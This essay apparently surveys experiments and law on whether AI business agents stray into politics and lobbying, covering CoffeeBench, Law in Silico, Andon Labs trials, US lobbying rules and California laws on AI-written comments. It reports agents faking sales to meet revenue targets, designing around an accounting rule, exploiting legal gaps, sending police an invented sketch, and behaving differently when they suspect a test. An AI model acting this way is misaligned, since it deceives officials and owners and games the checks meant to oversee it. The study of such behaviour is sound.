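On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 of revenue without gaining anything real. When a second GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two made a trade like this in all three runs. As the rival, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, replying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

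Sugiura and colleagues also tried a net-income target of $8,000. Under simple accounting rules, a roaster that had bought a kilogram of coffee for $7 could sell it for $12,000 and record a profit of $11,993. It would buy a similar kilogram for $12,000, but that coffee would count as an asset, not an expense. The researchers could block this trick by revaluing unsold coffee at market prices at the end of the run. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the roasters made an inflated trade.

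| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation mostly worked, but the two GPT-6 Astra agents looked for a way around it. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. Companies do much the same when they design around a rule. The agents had no way to ask anyone to change the accounting rule, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have tried.

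Three runs per combination is very few, and Sonnet 5.5 only had to respond to proposals here. It might behave differently if it had to find a way to meet the target itself, with a more willing partner. Still, its refusals show that an agent can behave quite differently from its rival under the same pressure.

### When agents deal with lawmakers and officials

One simulation, *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), includes a legislature. Language models played a company, three workers, a judge and a legislator in an isolated town. The researchers told the company to maximise profit and allowed it to break the law if the likely gain was worth the risk. The company acted twice a month for four simulated months, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment six times.

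The company cut wages and spending on safety wherever the law allowed it. When the legislator closed one gap, the company moved to another, which Wang and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. It once paid $29.50 an hour when the legal minimum was $30, then went back to the minimum after the workers sued. In a version with no laws, it tried eight times to divide the workers, for example by offering some of them bonuses. In seven of these cases, fewer than two workers kept protesting.

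The company also used the courts. It filed an average of 6.8 lawsuits per run when Wang and colleagues biased the judge and legislator towards it, and 0.2 when they biased both officials towards the workers. The company therefore responded to which side officials favoured, but this doesn't show that it tried to change their minds.

Wang and colleagues write that in a corrupt legal system the company could exploit workers "by influencing legislators and judges". In that version, the researchers supplied the influence by setting a 70% chance that any decision in the workers' favour would be reversed, so the company did not have to bribe or persuade anyone. The main results include no case of the company asking the legislator for a better law.

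The company would have gained little by lobbying the legislator, which was instructed to change the law only if a monthly summary of lawsuits contained clear evidence of a problem. The company could have filed lawsuits to influence that summary, but Wang and colleagues interpret its lawsuits as a way to suppress the workers. The experiment is good evidence that an agent will exploit gaps in the law when it has permission to, but it reveals little about lobbying because the legislator had no reason to listen to a lobbyist.

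Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real premises, where they have to deal with officials. The agent that runs its café in Stockholm applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and sent them a sketch it had invented. The agent that runs its shop in San Francisco also struggled with permits.

These agents were trying to comply with rules, not change them. The sketch is more troubling than the application because it could have misled the police about the site. An official would have to check the agent's work whether it meant to mislead them or just produced a drawing because the application needed one.

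In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a larger trial with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing.

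The trial gave the agents hardly any reason to get involved in politics. Their businesses sold things like short-notice funeral programmes, and such sales don't usually depend on an official's decision. Also, 77 hours is too short for most political work. The rules banned cold outreach, meaning messages to people who hadn't asked for them, which would presumably include an unexpected email to a legislator.

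None of these studies and trials reports an agent lobbying without being told to. The closest any agent came to contacting the government unprompted was in an early vending-machine run, when a Claude model tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. The model was confused about a fee it owed and wasn't trying to change a law.

None of the tests gave an agent both a business that needed a new rule and an official it could persuade to make one, so they don't show whether agents would stay out of politics. They do show that agents sometimes try to influence rivals, suppliers and customers when their instructions don't mention it. Some agents might lobby more readily than they fixed prices, since they would need no excuse for it, or less readily, because they deal with suppliers every day but may never think about a legislator.

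### Would they do it outside a test?

Many of these agents suspected that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at cards isn't necessarily a liar elsewhere, and a model might similarly treat a simulated cartel as a move in a game.

But suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and avoided collusion because of them. So when a model suspects a test, we can't tell from that alone whether its results make it look too dangerous or too safe.

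Claude Fable 5.2 suspected even more strongly that it was being tested. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, it recalled a paper about the benchmark, including that each product had a price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model assumed the designers had set a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, since the designers did include dishonest suppliers and frequent refund requests. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th. As descriptions of these tests spread online and into training data, the results will become harder to interpret.

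Trials in real businesses only partly avoid this problem. An agent that has to satisfy the Stockholm police is dealing with real people, but it may not believe they are real. The real trials so far have also been few, short and closely watched.

The results also vary too much to support a general claim about AI agents. In the email study, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, though some models sent as few as 21 emails. Models from the same company differed from one another far more than the companies' averages did. More capable models didn't reliably behave better or worse. Choosing an agent because its previous version behaved well is risky, as the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 shows.

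Instructions may explain more of the misconduct than the models' characters do. Li and colleagues searched the 52 of 58 instruction files from the Arena runs that a computer could read, and found no terms related to deception or collusion. But such a search would miss the phrase "Do whatever it takes", which a Vending-Bench 2 prompt used in telling the model to maximise its bank balance. Some of the agents may have taken that phrase as permission for misconduct. The test is therefore a fair guide to how agents behave when an owner tells them that only the result matters, but not to how they behave under careful instructions.

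CoffeeBench provides the best evidence on this point because it varied the agents' instructions. Agents behaved well when told only to maximise income, but some faked sales when they were given a revenue target and threatened with losing their job. The comparison is imperfect because the revaluation rule had already removed most of the profit from fake sales in the first set of runs, so those agents had less to gain from misconduct and were also under less pressure.

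Sugiura and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud. The inflated trades stopped, and the agents instead tried to reach the target by legitimate means, such as selling coffee below cost. Fraud is easy to ban because no honest owner wants it, but a ban on lobbying would rule out something legal that the owner might have wanted.

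## Can an AI be kept to the technical work and out of politics?

An owner who wants an agent to stay out of politics can give it a scope limit, which restricts the kinds of action it may take towards its goal. A one-sentence ban stopped the fake sales in the coffee-market simulation, but politics is harder to ban than fraud because a firm's technical and political work often involve the same facts and officials.

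An imaginary start-up wants to deliver medicine and meals by drone in American cities and has told an AI agent to get the service to market. Suppose the federal aviation regulator requires a pilot to keep each drone in sight, which makes deliveries too expensive, but will waive the requirement for a firm that shows it can fly safely by other means. The regulator has also proposed a general rule that would make such waivers unnecessary. A state legislature is considering a bill to ban low flights over homes.

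The table lists nine things the agent might do, roughly from most technical to most political, and shows how three possible limits would apply if the agent read them literally.

| Act | No contact with officials | Contact only on the firm's own application | Any lawful contact a person has approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Designing the drone to comply | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
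| Applying for a waiver | A person must send it | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Answering the agency's technical question | A person must reply | Allowed if it concerns the waiver | Needs approval |
| Meeting agency staff | Blocked | Allowed if it concerns the waiver | Needs approval |
| Filing a public comment on the proposed rule | Blocked | Blocked | Needs approval |
| Commissioning a safety study | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
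| Asking customers to write to lawmakers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Donating to a campaign | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Even the strictest limit allows one of the most political acts, appealing to customers. The agent can email ten thousand of them about the low-flight bill without contacting an official itself, much as Uber appealed to its riders. A careful owner would explicitly ban such appeals and donations.

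### What each limit costs and what gets past it

Banning the agent from all contact with officials mainly delays the start-up. Suppose the regulator asks 30 questions about the waiver, one after another, and an employee takes two working days to check and send each of the agent's answers. That adds 12 weeks, or $3 million if each week of delay costs the firm $250,000. The ban does ensure that a person checks the agent's work, which can be valuable. The agent at Andon Labs' Stockholm café sent the police a sketch it had invented, and someone who had to forward the sketch might have noticed.

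The ban wouldn't keep the agent's arguments away from officials. The agent could write a briefing against the low-flight bill for a human lobbyist, and a legislator would hear much the same case as if the agent had emailed her. It could also publish a technical paper that influences an amendment through a staff member's chatbot, without contacting anyone in Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* describes how congressional staff use chatbots to sort letters from voters, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One representative's office filed a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded".

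If the agent may contact officials about the firm's own application, the firm gets most of the lost time back. It still can't use the agent to argue for the general rule or against the state bill, but people can do that work, so the firm loses only the extra cost of paying them. The agent would find it hard to keep to the application in conversation. Suppose an official on a call about the waiver asks whether the noise limit in the proposed general rule is realistic. An honest answer would help with a technical question and also influence a rule for the whole industry. The agent could pass the question to a person, but it would first have to notice that the subject had changed.

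Requiring approval for each contact is the limit that loses the firm the fewest opportunities. It allows campaigns that the owner orders or accepts, and rules out any that the agent would run unasked or in secret. But an agent can write far more than a manager can read. If it proposes 400 messages a week and she spends five minutes on each, she needs about 33 hours. She might start approving messages after a glance, or approve a whole campaign at once, and then the limit would restrict very little. She also sees only the options the agent chose to show her.

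### How American law defines a lobbyist

Lawmakers have had to draw similar lines for people. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organisations that employ lobbyists to register and report, so it has to distinguish lobbying from a company's other dealings with the government.

The Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication to a "covered" official on behalf of a client. It must concern legislation, a federal rule or policy, the running of a federal programme (including permits and licences), or a nomination that needs Senate approval. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president, and senior or politically appointed people in the executive branch. Most career civil servants are not covered, so the drone firm could press an ordinary safety engineer at the regulator for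 months without making a lobbying contact.

Even with covered officials, the Act makes 19 exceptions. Several apply to the drone firm:

- A communication that a law, regulation or permit requires is exempt, which would cover much of the waiver application.
- So is written information that an official has specifically asked for.
- A request for a meeting is exempt if it doesn't try to influence the official, but an attempt to persuade her at the meeting would count.
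- A written comment in a public proceeding is exempt, even if it asks for a rule that would make the firm rich.

The safety study isn't a lobbying contact, but it counts as "lobbying activity" if the firm intends, at the time of the work, to use it in lobbying contacts. The same study could therefore be engineering or lobbying, depending on why the firm commissioned it. Appeals to customers fall outside the federal definition, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), but states can be stricter. Hawaii counts asking people to contact their legislators as lobbying, according to the Hawaii State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting* (2026).

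An owner could use some of these distinctions, but not all of them, to limit an agent's scope. Congress wanted to reveal private influence, so it had little reason to make firms report public comments, which anyone can already read. But an owner who wants the agent to stay out of politics might well want to block those comments.

### When software makes the contact

The Act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact and who, over a three-month period, spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. It doesn't mention software. An AI agent isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't earn a wage.

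A company has to register only if at least one of its people meets the definition of a lobbyist. The guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while another spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client. Like the second lawyer, an agent could do all the research and drafting for the drone firm while an executive spent an hour a week sending the results to Congress, and the firm would report nothing.

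If the agent sent the messages itself, a court might treat them as the executive's own contacts, since she controls the software. She would still spend far less than 20% of her time on them. The guidance also exempts an organisation that spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. If each email cost 50 cents in computing fees, the agent could send 10,000 for $5,000, well under that limit.

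Counting agents as individuals wouldn't solve the problem, because a firm could use a new copy for each email to Congress, so that no copy ever made a second contact. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask how many agents are involved. They argue that the law needs at least to tie every AI action to a human principal. For lobbying, Congress could count all the messages sent on a firm's behalf, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

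Recent changes to lobbying rules mostly still measure human time. In January 2026, Canada lowered the threshold at which a company must register from 32 hours of lobbying in four weeks to eight (Ganguly, 2026, *When "Business as Usual" Becomes Lobbying*). A bill in Congress would lower the American threshold from 20% of a person's time to 10%. It would also count paid advisers who direct or substantially influence lobbying contacts, according to congress.wiki's *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*. That might cover an executive who tells an AI agent whom to email, but she could easily spend less than 10% of her time doing so.

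Much political work already goes unreported in federal lobbying disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists strategic advice, paid grassroots campaigns, public relations and polling among the activities that are largely exempt from disclosure. An AI agent could do much of this work without writing to an official.

### New rules on AI-written comments

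Lawmakers have acted faster on public comments, partly because of a case in California. In June 2025, Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, and its board rejected the plan. The comments appeared to be AI-generated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, reports that when staff checked a small sample, at least three people said they hadn't written to the agency. Insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision. A public affairs consultant had sent them through an AI-powered platform, so this wasn't an agent acting on its own initiative.

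California responded with two laws. Lobbyists were already banned from faking public support, and in July 2026 one of the laws extended the ban to the organisations that employ them, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026). The ban also covers writing to officials in a real person's name without consent. The law's author wanted to stop "AI generated fictitious people" from posing as constituents, according to a California Legislature analysis. But a firm that used an AI agent in place of lobbyists might not count as a lobbyist employer.

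The other law, signed on 30 September, fills part of this gap. It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has dealt with a government agency. It also provides that an AI agent isn't a "person" or "member of the public" under seven California laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and rulemaking (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The drone firm's agent therefore has no right of its own to comment on a state drone rule.

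People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would, but that permission mentions only natural persons. The drone firm is a "person" under the rulemaking law because corporations are, but it is unclear under the new law whether the firm's agent can file comments for it. A human employee could file the same text without raising the question.

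Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the law because they thought it would obstruct public participation without doing much about fraud. The final law leaves out lobbying. An earlier draft covered the state's lobbying statute and excluded "nonhuman entities" from the term "person", which in that statute includes companies. The state's political ethics regulator, the FPPC, warned that the draft might upset existing duties.

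Federal proposals focus on checking who sent a comment. In July 2026 Rep. Clay Higgins of Louisiana reintroduced a bill to make agencies verify that comments come from humans, according to his office. The House had passed a version in 2024. GovInfo's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) summarises that version as requiring verification "to the greatest extent possible". A Senate bill on public lands goes further, with a plan for the Bureau of Land Management to consider comments only from US citizens and to deter comments made with AI, according to Congress Docket's *American Voices in Federal Lands Act* (2025).

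Such checks might encourage agents or their owners to hide that the agents are AI. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. One complained that websites blocked it whether or not it admitted to being a bot, so it gained nothing by being honest. Schneier accepted that a person might have written the emails, but the incentive is the same either way. If an agency rejects every comment labelled as AI-written, firms will stop labelling theirs.

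The same email also illustrates a weakness of scope limits. The sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules against borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. These rules did not stop it from writing to a stranger. A drone firm that gave its agent only rules about honesty would have left it free to write to every member of Congress.

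### Success in the world and success on the bench

Some people doubt that any list of banned acts can keep an agent out of politics if its owner judges it by real-world success. The drone service succeeds only if officials allow it, so an agent told to make it succeed has reason to consider those officials in everything it does, including its technical choices.

For example, suppose the agent can choose the firm's first route. A meal route would earn $3 million, while a route carrying medicine to a rural hospital would earn $2 million. The hospital is in the district of the state senator whose committee will decide on the low-flight bill. If defeating the bill is worth $200 million to the firm, and a popular local service raises the chance of defeat by one percentage point, the hospital route is worth another $2 million, or $4 million in all. The agent would choose it for political reasons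 without contacting an official or breaking any of the three limits. The choice might also help the hospital's patients, so it isn't obvious that anyone should prevent it.

The opposing argument is that firms already divide this work between people. Engineers design the drone, lawyers file the application and lobbyists talk to the senator. A firm could give an agent only the engineer's job and judge it on measurements such as range, noise and failure rate. The agent would then gain nothing by favouring the senator's district, and a person would choose the route.

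This solves the problem in the route example, but people still have to choose the targets. To do that they have to predict what officials will accept, which is partly a political judgement. If the regulator would accept a drone that makes 60 decibels of noise, a firm that sets a target of 55 may waste a year of engineering. The firm would also lose any insight the agent might have had into which cheap design change would persuade the regulator.

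The measurements must also be independent of officials. If the agent is scored on whether the drone passes the regulator's noise test, it could raise its score by getting the test changed, as Volkswagen tried to do when it asked the European Commission to delete high-speed road tests. Scoring the agent against a fixed noise level, measured by the firm's own engineers, would avoid this.

Technical and political roles overlap among humans too. Engineers brief lobbyists, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act counts research as lobbying activity when a firm intends to use it in contacts with officials, though doing that research doesn't make an engineer a lobbyist. Most engineers probably stay out of politics because they have other work to do and know few legislators. Other work is less of a barrier for an AI model, which can design a rotor and draft an amendment in the same afternoon.

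A firm can't stop an engineer from writing to her senator in the evening, but it can run an agent without email or any other way to reach the outside world. It could give one agent the design work, let another communicate only through the regulator's application website, and leave the rest to people. These restrictions prevent direct contact more reliably than a job description does, but they are weaker if the agents can message each other or if one can change another's permissions.

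Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for companies run by AI that could help with enforcement. Each of the company's actions would need a digital certificate tracing it to the company and its human owners, and a regulator could ignore any message without one. But an AI manager would give permissions to the agents below it. A limit on those agents would therefore be only as reliable as the manager, unless the human owners could set permissions that the manager couldn't change.

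Regulators have the same trouble with fixed roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act assumes lawmakers can divide responsibility between clearly separated human actors, such as the company that builds a system and the one that uses it. According to the paper, this assumption becomes "brittle" when an agent can act and adapt on its own. The argument is about legal responsibility and doesn't rule out restricting an agent's tools, but it suggests that if a restricted agent misleads a regulator, the developer and the drone firm may each blame the other.

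Nobody seems to have tested these limits on an agent whose business depends on an official's decision. The coffee-market simulation gives some reason to expect agents to obey a clear ban, but two of its agents looked for a way around an accounting rule that blocked their fake profits. A useful experiment would give copies of an agent the drone firm's problem, ban political work, and score some copies on deliveries and others on engineering measurements. If only the copies scored on deliveries chose the senator's district, the scoring would have influenced their choice more than the ban did.

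### Pressure from rivals

A firm might also relax its limit on an agent's political work because its rivals have none. Suppose 200 towns are each considering drone rules, and a human lobbyist costs $3,000 per town while an agent costs $20. A firm that keeps its agent out of politics would pay $600,000 for work that costs its rival $4,000. The difference would matter little to a large firm, but it would be about 30% of the cash of a start-up with $2 million.

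Congress provides some evidence of this pressure, though from staff using chatbots rather than from agents lobbying. The House bought 6,000 licences for Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft designed to refuse requests to criticise parties or politicians. Both chambers have also approved other chatbots, so staff aren't limited to one that refuses. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a press secretary who complained that her office's stricter limits put it at a disadvantage, because it could publish far more opinion articles if it used AI more freely. People familiar with the House's operations said one reason for adopting AI quickly was to keep pace with the executive branch.

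House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation or sharing constituents' information with it. But most staff members interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline. Senator Elissa Slotkin has kept stricter limits and checks compliance with unannounced inspections, so an office can resist the pressure. However, a drone firm might lose money by being careful, which her office doesn't.

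A law that kept every firm's agents away from officials would remove the rival's advantage. It would also make political work expensive again for everyone, which would suit established firms that already employ lobbyists. The start-up could afford to have an agent write to 200 towns, but probably not to send people. Allowing agents to contact officials but requiring firms to disclose it would burden the start-up less, and would let each town see how many of the letters it received came from the same company.
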